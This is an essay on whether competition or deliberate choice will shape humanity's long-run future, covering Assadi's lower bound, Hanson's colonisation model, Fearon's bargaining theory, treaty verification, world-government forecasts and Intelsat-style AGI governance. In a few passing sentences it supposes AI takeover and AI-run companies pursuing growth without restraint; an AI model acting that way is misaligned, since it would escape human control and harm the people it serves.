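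In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explained that he means what people would have chosen beforehand. The timing matters because competition can change people's preferences. If workers evolve to love working all day, they may be content with a world that their ancestors would have rejected. He also said that he cares mainly about whether anyone can choose, which is not quite what the definition says, since an unguided process could, by luck, produce the world that people would have picked.

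The definition of an evolutionary future leaves open whether it is bad. A world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent such a future. Assadi uses the chance that all three are missing as a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future.

### From foragers to digital workers

Assadi's historical example is farming. Land feeds more people when farmed than when used for hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. Even a small advantage would have been enough, because if farmers' annual growth rate were just 0.1 percentage points higher than foragers', two initially equal populations would differ by a factor of 20 after 3,000 years.

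Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen farming for the whole species. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. He admits that no one from the period left memoirs and that some people may have preferred a settled life. The Andaman Islanders, whom farmers could not reach for most of history, went on foraging, which is a little indirect evidence that not everyone wanted to farm.

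Digital minds, whether AI systems or computer copies of human brains, could go through a similar change much faster. Employers could copy the most productive ones and edit the rest. If the number of copies doubled every month, one worker would become more than a million in 20 months. Over time, the workforce might become more focused, fonder of work or more afraid of doing badly. Assadi compares this with whales, which lost their feet once they had no use for them. Digital minds might similarly lose interest in music. In a more extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Even if somebody later stopped the competition, it would already have shaped the minds deciding what to do next.

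Competition could also fix a practice in place without changing anyone's values. Farming societies gave way to industrial ones because new technology changed which practices gave an advantage. If technology stopped advancing, the practices that were winning at the time might never be displaced.

Modern life doesn't look much like this. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and using more of it would probably make them more competitive. Assadi thinks the present may be an unusual period. People live well above subsistence because economies are growing faster than populations, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour what works best at any one stage. If there is a limit to how efficiently anyone can do each task, growth must eventually slow, and a growing population could then use up the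 surplus.

It is unclear whether the population would keep growing. Groups with many children, such as the Amish, might come to make up most of humanity. But according to the title of a research note that Assadi recommends, passing high fertility from parents to children is not sufficient for long-term population growth. This objection is weaker for digital minds, since a few owners could make as many as they could afford to run.

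### Burning the cosmic commons

Space settlement could select for expansion in the same way. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch more spacecraft. In the model, nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonies act independently on different values, and settlement continues long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

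Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, and let *A* be the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. The average number of survivors is

*G* = *N*/*A*

Suppose *G*, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, is above one at the frontier. A colony there could launch earlier, before it had built up as many resources, or send its seeds farther. Fewer would survive, but its descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's. This remains possible until *G* falls to one. At a stable frontier, a colony that launches a thousand seeds therefore loses 999 of them on average, because the colonists have put all their extra productive power into speed.

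The model also suggests how much a colony would sacrifice to protect its seeds. If a journey is so dangerous that only one seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger per light year raises the odds to one in a million, because the chance of survival becomes the square root of what it was. A colony would therefore give up a trillion ordinary seeds for a million tougher ones.

Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up if they kept their ancestors' preferences, rather than stay to build lasting civilisations. They would leave most starlight and much else unused if collecting it took too long to pay off. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. His main aim was to show that a wave of alien colonists might have passed through our region of space and left it looking empty. A slower wave with different values could come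 later and use what remained, and Hanson says his analysis doesn't deal with this properly.

He also left out agreements between colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The number of generations matters too. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 100 light years would take about a thousand generations, which is plenty of time for selection. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which needs few generations. If spacecraft went directly from the solar system to every star, as MacAskill imagines, selection would have almost no effect during the first wave.

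### Why rational powers don't simply agree

Powers that saw such a future coming would have a reason to agree on limits. Suppose there are ten of them, and each can adopt a practice that benefits it by 3 but harms every power, itself included, by 1. Each power gains 2 by adopting the practice, whatever the others do. But if all ten adopt it, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. They would all be better off with a ban, though each would prefer to be exempt from it.

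The same puzzle arises with war. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that an explanation of war has to show why states can't find that settlement, and that the lack of a government to stop them from fighting isn't enough of an explanation.

In his model, two states divide something worth 1 in total, such as a territory. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take everything. War costs the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, measured in the same units. A therefore expects *p* − *c*ₐ from fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*ᵦ. If neither likes or dislikes risk, both prefer peace when A's share *x* satisfies

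*p* − *c*ₐ < *x* < *p* + *c*ᵦ

If state A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each side harm equal to 10% of the value of what is at stake, any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both than fighting. The range is as wide as the harm to the two sides combined, and wider if the states dislike risk. A state whose leader likes gambling might prefer war, but Fearon doubts that there have been many such leaders, with Hitler a possible exception.

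Fearon doesn't find it very convincing to blame war on disputes that seem to have no middle ground, such as which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He argues that states could pay each other, link the dispute to another one or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when states can't divide what they are fighting over.

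### How secrets and broken promises lead to war

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. With costs of 10% each, the outcomes look like this:

| A's estimate of its chances | B's estimate of A's chances | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| 65% | 55% | 55% | 65% | Yes |
| 75% | 50% | 65% | 60% | No |
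| 100% | 0% | 90% | 10% | No |

A deal is possible only if the estimates differ by less than the combined losses from war, here 20 percentage points. Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate, so any disagreement between them must come from something only one side knows. They could share what they know, but a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so its rival has little reason to believe it. Giving proof may also be dangerous. Assadi points out that the United States might struggle to show that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy.

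Even states that agree about the odds of winning a war may have a commitment problem, since either might later break the deal. Assadi imagines a favoured country, A, that takes 60% of the disputed resources, grows stronger and demands more from its rival, B. If those resources raised A's chance of winning a later war from 60% to 90%, the new bargaining range would run from 80% to 100%, leaving B with 20% at most. Fighting today is worth 30% to B, if a war would settle the matter for good. A would promise not to ask for more, but nobody could enforce that promise, so B attacks.

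With these costs, B does better by fighting whenever it expects A's chance to rise by more than 20 points, unless A can compensate it in advance. Powell likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down and lead to war. A sudden lead in AI could be one of the largest such shifts so far.

Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational or who leave the burdens of war to their soldiers and citizens, so real powers may do worse than his model predicts. Assadi thinks the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had known it would be a total war. An agreement to limit digital workers would face the same two obstacles as a peace treaty. Each power would have reason to hide how advanced its workers were, and one that cheated for a few years might become strong enough to ignore the others' complaints.

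### What could make agreements hold

People have often shared scarce resources without a government forcing them to. Assadi describes one case studied by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats wouldn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Swiss and Japanese farmers have managed common land without the state for centuries.

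These cases show that people can protect a common resource without a government or private ownership. They give less reason to hope that great powers can do the same, because a fisher who took someone else's spot would be easy to catch and would not gain the means to take over the rest of the harbour.

Money held in escrow could make cheating more expensive. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. If cheating would gain a country *g* and the others would catch it with probability *q*, the deposit *D* deters cheating when

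*qD* > *g*

If a country could gain $10 billion by breaking the treaty and has a 50% chance of getting caught, it would take a deposit of more than $20 billion to deter it. Someone must also hold the money and be able to keep it from a great power. Cryptographic escrow services might eventually do this without a bank or a government, though so far mostly criminals have used them, for example in ransomware attacks. No deposit would be large enough if breaking the treaty could bring control of the world.

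Better verification would help with both of Fearon's problems. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs let somebody show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a state might one day prove how strong it is while keeping its secrets. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show that they would fight, but today's are poor. AI negotiators might also help, since two states could give them confidential information, let them find a fair deal and delete them afterwards.

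All of this depends on both sides trusting the equipment. In 2015, the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped run a programming contest. As its *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* explains, entrants had to write innocent-looking code with a hidden malicious function. In the scenario, two countries had agreed to dismantle warheads. Inspection software would compare each object with a known warhead and report only "yes" or "no", to protect design secrets. The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote a program that secretly changed how much of the data it analysed. An object with very little nuclear material could then pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

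The contest is good evidence that reading code is not enough to make it safe, but it doesn't show that cheating would always work. Åkesson's trick might have failed in a programming language designed for mathematical proofs about what a program does. But the two sides could still misunderstand what such a proof covers.

Rivals have the same difficulty if they build machines together to enforce their agreements. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested such "treaty bots", which would act on their own once the parties switched them on. Such a machine could make a promise binding even after one side became much stronger, which is what B needs in the example above. But each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden a way to disable it.

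Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid the problem by showing each other their code. An AI that could prove it would keep its promises wouldn't need an enforcer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent. Assadi isn't convinced. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than people would from each other's brain scans. They might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but each would also have to show that it was running the code it displayed.

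### Would people come to want the same things?

Agreement would be easier if people wanted similar things. In Assadi's example, two socialists handing out political leaflets would share the printing costs, but a socialist and a conservative would not. If the socialist and the conservative disagree about which policies work, better social science might bring them together. They might also come to agree because there are moral facts to discover, or because everyone would arrive at the same values after enough reflection.

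Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* argues that a very good future could be likely even though few possible futures are that good. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. The comparison works only if people share an aim. Engineers could test whether a design flew, but there may be no such test for values.

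Growing wealth might also reduce conflict. A rich neighbour is more tempting to rob, but people gain less from each additional dollar as they get richer. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues from empirical evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for the second effect to outweigh the first. As Assadi notes, this is only a fact about modern human psychology. Competition between digital minds might favour those that are never satisfied.

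### Does competition destroy what people value?

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argue that selection need not eliminate kindness. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people has as much reason to gain power as someone who wants a universe full of copies of himself. Both can compete as hard as possible now and use what they gain to pursue their goals later. Christiano thinks that selection favours patience, just as patient investors end up with most of the money. On this view, kind creatures competed less successfully in the past mainly because they helped others straight away and didn't plan for the distant future.

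A civilisation that wants to create good lives might be able to expand through space almost as fast as any other. Its spacecraft could carry instructions to expand first and create those lives once there was nothing left to claim. If the weight of the instructions slowed a spacecraft by a trillionth, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can go, so even a slightly slower civilisation might get nearly its full share.

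Patience matters more the longer the competition lasts. Suppose two powers start out equal, but one spends a little on what it values and so shrinks by 0.05% each year relative to the other. After 1,000 years it still has 38% of their combined resources, but after 10,000 years it has less than 1%. If it had waited, it would still have half. But a power that can never safely stop competing will never get to spend anything on what it values, whatever its values are.

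Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that some altruists could survive this way, but expects them to remain a minority. Companies and governments already plan strategically, and he doesn't see how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient as altruists. Much of today's kindness comes from emotions that nobody adopted as a strategy, and competition could weed these out. He thinks values will probably change a lot even without much selection, as they have in recent centuries.

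Other critics attack the assumptions behind the optimistic view. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Christiano's essay, *Why might the future be good?*, points out that somebody must build agents with stable long-term goals, and give them values we would recognise, before much more evolution happens. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, disputes all three of Christiano's main premises: that people who care about the long term will have disproportionate influence, that they will share his values, and that the future will then be good. It concludes that the question remains deeply uncertain. Hanson, in the blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, says that when successful strategies include altruism, it is usually a way to assert prestige or reach deals that benefit both sides. Such altruism would do little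 for those with nothing to offer in return.

Shulman and Christiano show that competition need not drive concern for others to zero. Their argument is strongest for agents that can copy their goals exactly and know that the race will end. Human institutions cannot reliably do either. Patience also would not stop the waste, because kind and selfish colonists would burn the same resources while racing each other.

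### Steering without a single ruler

In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think people could bring these pressures under control without handing power to one ruler. Physics, biological evolution and culture have shaped history without foresight. Humans can plan ahead, but mostly on a small scale. The transition would happen if deliberate steering became strong enough to control which new forces could gain influence, and to keep that control.

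People can choose their shared future only if a person, or a group able to act together, has enough power, understands where new developments are leading and cares about the long run. Many people with different aims could meet these conditions. They could still make most decisions separately, as long as they noticed dangerous trends early and agreed to head them off. A liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate might be an example.

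AI could help by improving forecasts and negotiations, but it could also make the problem worse. A company today can act on some principles, partly because its competitors can't grow without limit and are owned and staffed by people with consciences. Companies run by AI might have neither restraint, and competition could then eliminate any organisation that cared about something besides growth. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D still think that somebody will very probably gain this kind of control eventually. They expect this to be harder for a group than for a single ruler, because the group's members would have to reconcile their aims and predict how they would affect each other.

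A reader of the essay objected that the group would have to control all competition forever, including competition inside its own decision-making, since people and machines often learn by trying several things and keeping what works. Complete control may not be necessary, because a society could tolerate small contests as long as it could always stop those that threatened to change its direction.

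Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D distinguish their idea from Bostrom's singleton. They say that a society could steer its future without solving all its internal disputes, and that a singleton might not care about the long run. But a group that could stop every dangerous competitor could presumably stop its own strongest member from leaving and rearming. It would then be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even without a ruler or a common government. If it couldn't stop that member, a single defection might restart the competition.

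## Which outcome should count as the default?

Competition can shape the long-run future only if the world stays divided for a long time, and few writers have said how likely that is. Most of them use a phrase such as "reasonably likely" instead of a number, and their estimates are for different outcomes and dates.

### What people have predicted

In 2005, Bostrom thought an eventual singleton more likely than not. He also thought that "enlightened resistance" could lower the chance if a singleton's costs and risks outweighed its benefits. His forecast presumably allows for such efforts, so it isn't quite a forecast of the default, which is what would happen without them. Most other predictions have the same problem.

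In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls a world government "pretty likely eventually", partly because people are so eager to decide their future collectively. He doesn't expect one soon, because today's forms of government seem to him to get less competent and less accountable as they grow, and a world government would meet strong resistance. Even if one were set up, it probably wouldn't last long. He thinks this might change with futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world government run this way might be competent enough to survive, even if it had terrible goals.

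In August 2025, MacAskill called it "reasonably likely" that a global hegemon (one country or group of allies far more powerful than all the others) would arise in the decades after AGI. His reason is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. His closest numerical estimate is that about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be (measured as variance) will be resolved this century. That estimate covers extinction, AI takeover and every kind of lock-in, including a permanent division of the world.

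A year later, Goldstein and Salib described a far future of loosely federated worlds, though they see no "obvious path from AGI to a dominant institution" in liberal democracies. In this future, some planets mostly govern themselves, large regions share a few constitutional ground rules, and the rules get weaker as more members join. Such a federation too might be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if something could enforce even those few rules on its strongest member.

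Surveys give more exact answers but cover shorter periods. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 experts in November and December 2025 for *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). Only 7% expected the United States to be the dominant power in 2036, and 4% expected China. About nine in ten expected a world with two or more centres of power. Nearly three-quarters thought the United States would still have the strongest military, so most of them evidently believed a country could lead militarily without dominating. Of all respondents, 85% expected at least one more country or territory to get nuclear weapons by 2036, which would make domination harder. But more than 40% expected another world war, and past world wars have led to new attempts at global government.

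These were mostly geostrategists from the think tank's own network. Half were American, and about three-quarters were over 50. They are a reasonable group to ask about the next decade of diplomacy, but they have no obvious expertise in intelligence explosions.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about whether one government will govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* put the combined forecast of 145 people at 6%, with a range from 2% to about 17%. By October 2025 the forecast was 7%, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' 2018 question about giant cities.

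Forecasts this far ahead deserve some caution. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a half-joking argument that forecasters on a similar Metaculus question about human extinction should give it the lowest possible probability, because if they are wrong nobody will be left to care about the score. The world government question doesn't have this flaw, but its forecasters must still wait more than 70 years for a result, so they have little reason to work hard on it.

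In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of lasting totalitarianism is much lower than Caplan's 5%. It describes his figure as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, although he meant a totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years. Both estimates concern only the worst kind of world government, so someone could put that risk at 1% and still think some kind of world government is more likely than not.

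| Forecast | Outcome | When | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2025 survey | American or Chinese dominance | 2036 | 11% of experts expect it |
| Metaculus, 2025 | One government over 80% of people and output | By 2100 | 7% |
| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian world government lasting 1,000 years or more | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Hegemon | Decades after AGI | "Reasonably likely" |
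| Goldstein and Salib, 2026 | Dominant institution | After AGI emerges in liberal democracies | No "obvious path" |
| Bostrom, 2005 | Singleton | Eventually | More likely than not |
| Hanson | World government | Eventually, but not soon | "Pretty likely" |

### Where the forecasters really disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from looking at different time spans. If the chance of a world government forming were a constant 0.1% a year, it would be about 7% by 2100 and 63% within 1,000 years. So one person could agree with both the Metaculus forecasters and Bostrom.

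Some of it also comes from the choice of outcome. Suppose that by "reasonably likely" MacAskill means 40%. He cites a Metaculus forecast of a 77% chance that AGI arrives by 2045, and multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance of a hegemon later this century. That would be more than four times the Metaculus figure for a single government. But a country with 95% of the world's output and 5% of its people would be a hegemon, and it would not meet the Metaculus conditions unless it also governed most of the other 95% of people.

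MacAskill disagrees with Goldstein and Salib about how one institution could become dominant. Considering a longer horizon won't resolve this, because all three are already writing about the world after AGI. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people would consent to a dominant institution, but the route MacAskill describes requires a large enough intelligence explosion rather than consent. MacAskill and Hadshar don't estimate the probability of an explosion that large, so evidence about how quickly AI improves once it does most AI research would do more to settle the disagreement than another survey of experts.

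Hanson and MacAskill differ on whether a world government would last. Hanson thinks one built on today's forms of government would probably fail, while MacAskill thinks AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. This may be the more important disagreement for the very long run.

### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi approaches the forecast from the other side and asks how likely it is that nothing will stop competition from shaping the future. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of his safeguards are missing, then

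P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Suppose someone puts these at 60%, 70% and 60%. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%.

The same numbers imply a 40% chance of a world government, an 18% chance of independent powers that coordinate well, and a 17% chance of independent powers that coordinate badly but are safe from each other. Several powers last in the other 60% of futures, but in more than half of those, good coordination or safety from each other could still hold competition back, so expecting many powers doesn't necessarily mean expecting an evolutionary future.

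The conditional probabilities matter because the failures are related. A world whose governments can't form a union may also be bad at keeping treaties. In a 2026 survey of 350 experts by the American think tank CFR, more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. They thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. This is some reason to put the second factor above 70% for the next few decades, but it is much weaker evidence about the next few thousand years.

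The first factor also needs the right horizon, because a world government formed in 2300 could still stop the competition. Using the 7% from Metaculus would put the probability of no world government at 93% and raise the bound to 39%, but it would miss a government formed that late. Counting a world government that fell apart after a century would be just as wrong.

The three probabilities assume that humanity survives and stays in control. To account for the risk that it doesn't, Assadi multiplies the result by the chance that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. Using that figure lowers 25% to 21%, and a 40% chance of extinction or AI takeover would lower it to 15%. But an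 AI takeover, unlike extinction, could still lead to either one power or many. A single AI system in control of everything would be a singleton, while several rival systems might compete much as countries do.

The true probability could be well above the bound, because a world government might permit competition it could stop, or might arrive after competition had already changed what people wanted. And as Assadi notes, choosing the future takes a great deal of knowledge about the long-run effects of different policies, and that knowledge may never exist. If only half of the futures with at least one safeguard were chosen, the probability of an evolutionary future would be about 63%.

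The bound could also be lower if there is a fourth way to avoid an evolutionary future. Assadi says only that it is difficult to see how civilisation could avoid one without any of the three safeguards. Patient altruists of the kind Shulman and Christiano describe might keep competing and still bring about roughly the world people would have chosen. If we give this a 20% chance of working, the bound falls from 25% to 20%.

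Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, though he doesn't argue for any particular number. Someone could get the bound below 1% by putting each factor at 20%. That means being 80% sure of a world government, 80% sure of strong coordination if no world government forms, and 80% sure of a strong defensive advantage if both are missing. The alternative is to be nearly certain of one of them.

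### Which kind of permanence comes first

Assadi's bound treats a world government as something that either exists or doesn't, but world governments might come and go many times before anything became permanent. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what would then decide the final outcome.

The model starts with a divided world. Each year there is a chance λ that somebody unifies it, and a chance δ that the division becomes permanent. Each unified order becomes permanent with probability *q*. Otherwise it eventually breaks up, and the world is divided again.

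Let *P* be the chance that the world ends up unified for good. Unification comes before permanent division with probability λ/(λ + δ). The unified order then either becomes permanent, with probability *q*, or breaks up, which leaves the same chance *P* as before:

*P* = λ/(λ + δ) × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*P*]

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = λ*q*/(λ*q* + δ)

With λ = 0.1% a year, *q* = 5% and δ = 0.01% a year, λ*q* is 0.005% a year. That is half of δ, so the chance of ending up unified is one third.

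| Assumptions | A world government at some point | Unified for good |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1%, *q* = 5%, δ = 0.01% | 91% | 33% |
| Unification ten times as likely each year (λ = 1%) | 99% | 83% |
| Unified orders more likely to become permanent (*q* = 50%) | 91% | 83% |
| Permanent division ten times as likely each year (δ = 0.1%) | 50% | 5% |

In the first row, a world government is almost certain to exist at some point, but the world is twice as likely to end up permanently divided as permanently unified. On average, there would be about six temporary world governments before the end. Their duration would not affect the odds. If each lasted 10,000 years, humanity would spend about nine-tenths of the time before the final order under a single government, but the chance of ending up unified would still be one third.

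In the very long run, the answer depends on whether world government or a division among many powers becomes permanent first. The historical trend towards larger states is evidence about λ. It is very weak evidence about *q*, since no world government has ever existed, and about δ, since no division of the world has ever become permanent. The default therefore depends on the date. For 2036 or 2100, both surveys of the question favour many powers. Over several thousand years, at least one period of world government may be more likely than not. Nobody has good enough estimates of *q* and δ to say which outcome would eventually be permanent.

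Hanson describes a similar contest in *Our Likely Future Filter*. He is trying to explain why the universe looks empty, and asks what might stop a civilisation like ours from spreading to the stars. In one of his four endings, free expeditions settle other star systems and the galaxy becomes too large and varied for anyone to control. In another, a world government on Earth becomes entrenched and stops such expeditions from leaving. He thinks this is the biggest obstacle ahead. (The other two are a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers, and settlement under Earth's permanent control, which he finds pretty unlikely.)

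Hanson accepts that our civilisation may fall first, but he expects the next one to centralise too, so world government would have repeated chances to become permanent. Once innovation had run out, it would only have to keep its existing abilities and its hold on Earth. He gives no rates, and he doesn't show that entrenchment would come before the first free expedition. A few successful launches might make division permanent, whereas a government has to prevent every launch for as long as anyone can attempt one.

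### What the model assumes

The model's weakest assumption is that the rates stay constant. Advanced AI might concentrate much of the opportunity for either kind of permanence in a few decades. Suppose that for the next 50 years of division, λ is 1%, *q* is 50% and δ is 0.1%, and afterwards all three return to their original values. The chance of ending up unified then rises from 33% to about 46%, and nearly half of that 46% comes from the first 50 years.

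Assuming constant rates can also make a long future look nearly impossible. *The Time of Perils* points out that Ord's one-in-six risk per century, if it stayed constant, would add up to an 84% chance of extinction or collapse within 1,000 years. If the model included that risk, the world would have only about an 8% chance of reaching either permanent order. People who expect humanity to last usually think the danger will fall after a perilous period, and the chances of permanent unification and permanent division might fall too.

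The three numbers are also unlikely to be independent. AI police could make a world government permanent, but they could also make each of several rival states permanent, which would raise both *q* and δ. Strong defences would raise δ and lower λ. A cruel world government might leave people determined never to have another. One that began settling space before it broke up might leave colonies too far apart to reunite. A temporary world government can therefore matter a great deal if it changes what happens afterwards, even though how long it lasts doesn't matter in the model.

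Finally, perhaps no political order lasts forever. A reader of Hanson's essay doubted that any of his endings could hold for the half billion years in which Earth could still support advanced life. If no order is permanent, the share of time the world spends unified depends on how long world governments last. With λ at 0.1% a year, the world would be unified for about 12% of the future if they lasted 130 years on average, about as long as Taagepera's typical large state, and for 91% if they lasted 10,000 years.

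## What is worth funding if a world government is coming

If a foundation expects a world government to form and then be hard to change, its money will probably do the most good before and during the founding. A later parliament can repeal a tax law, but the rule that decides who sits in parliament may last as long as the government does. On this reasoning, the foundation should care more about who the founders are, what their charter allows and what values they give their AI systems than about any policy the government adopts later.

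How much more depends on how long founding terms last. Suppose the charter comes up for revision once a generation, and a clause survives each revision with probability *s*. The clause then lasts 1/(1 − *s*) generations on average, which is two if *s* is 50% and 100 if *s* is 99%. Suppose also that the foundation has a one in 1,000 chance of changing the clause at the founding, and a one in 20 chance of later winning an equally important law that lasts one generation. The founding is the better bet only if the clause would last more than 50 generations on average, so *s* has to be above 98%.

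The reasoning fails if early terms don't last, or if outsiders can't affect them. For example, a foundation's draft constitution is unlikely to influence a general who takes over the world with an army of robots. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill and Hadshar use as their precedent, provides some evidence on both points.

### What became of Intelsat's founding terms

In August 1962, Congress committed the United States to building a global satellite network with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it had not consulted those countries and had no serious plan for a joint project. A well-prepared outsider might have had some influence then. But within a month, the government had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote per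 country. Two years later, the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

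Even in 1964, the Americans could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed their votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

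What an institution's founders build under its first voting rules may matter more than the rules themselves. The guaranteed American majority in Intelsat lasted less than nine years, but the choice of geostationary satellites, made in the same period, outlasted it. These satellites could serve developing countries more cheaply than the medium-altitude network AT&T had planned, which needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served rich countries. The American government got them through Intelsat, and it was willing to give up votes later in return for control over early decisions like this one.

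The renegotiation worked partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to be in a stronger position later. An AGI project's lead might grow instead, in which case its interim terms would expire when its strongest member needed the others least. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to make such a trade.

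### Six terms for a founding agreement

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar recommend six features for an AGI project that might become a world government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns similar ideas into a draft treaty that specifies votes, members and dates.

They want a government to lead the project because company boards weren't designed to hold political power. The chief executive of a company with AGI could outwit the board or ignore it. But government leadership would give control of AGI to whoever already controls the army and the police. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the American state to take control of frontier AI anyway, and warns that trusting it blindly could produce a self-entrenching concentration of power. So government leadership is attractive only if something else restrains the government.

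MacAskill and Hadshar attribute that restraint to having several governments in charge, since the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the shares, eight other founders 15% together, and countries that follow the rules 10%. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

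This design has a gap. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or about 68%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The only check would then be the requirement for the founders' consent, which the treaty text at the end of the proposal leaves out. Paying lawyers to look for problems like this would be cheap, though it would help only if somebody adopted the text.

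Votes also mean little if the country with the computers can ignore them. Forethought would therefore put half the computing power outside the United States and give every founder access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. These measures would slow the project down, and involving more participants would give spies more opportunities. The measures might also fail, since a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and a government with soldiers in the building could try to seize it then.

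The case for limiting the coalition to democracies is partly practical, because the United States would probably refuse a global democracy that took away most of its power. MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one. Counting this way might be sensible for measuring the variety of moral views in government, but not for measuring whose interests the government protects, because billions of people would still have no vote.

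In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the proposed international project, the figure was 31%. The difference supports choosing those countries, but 31% is still high enough to worry about if the arrangement is supposed to last. Leaving China out could also lead to a race or a war.

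An interim agreement would let people design the permanent government later, when they understood the problem better and had AGI to help. The draft treaty sets a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Five years could be far too long if an intelligence explosion gave the project control of the world within months. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would bring the deadline forward if AI progress sped up.

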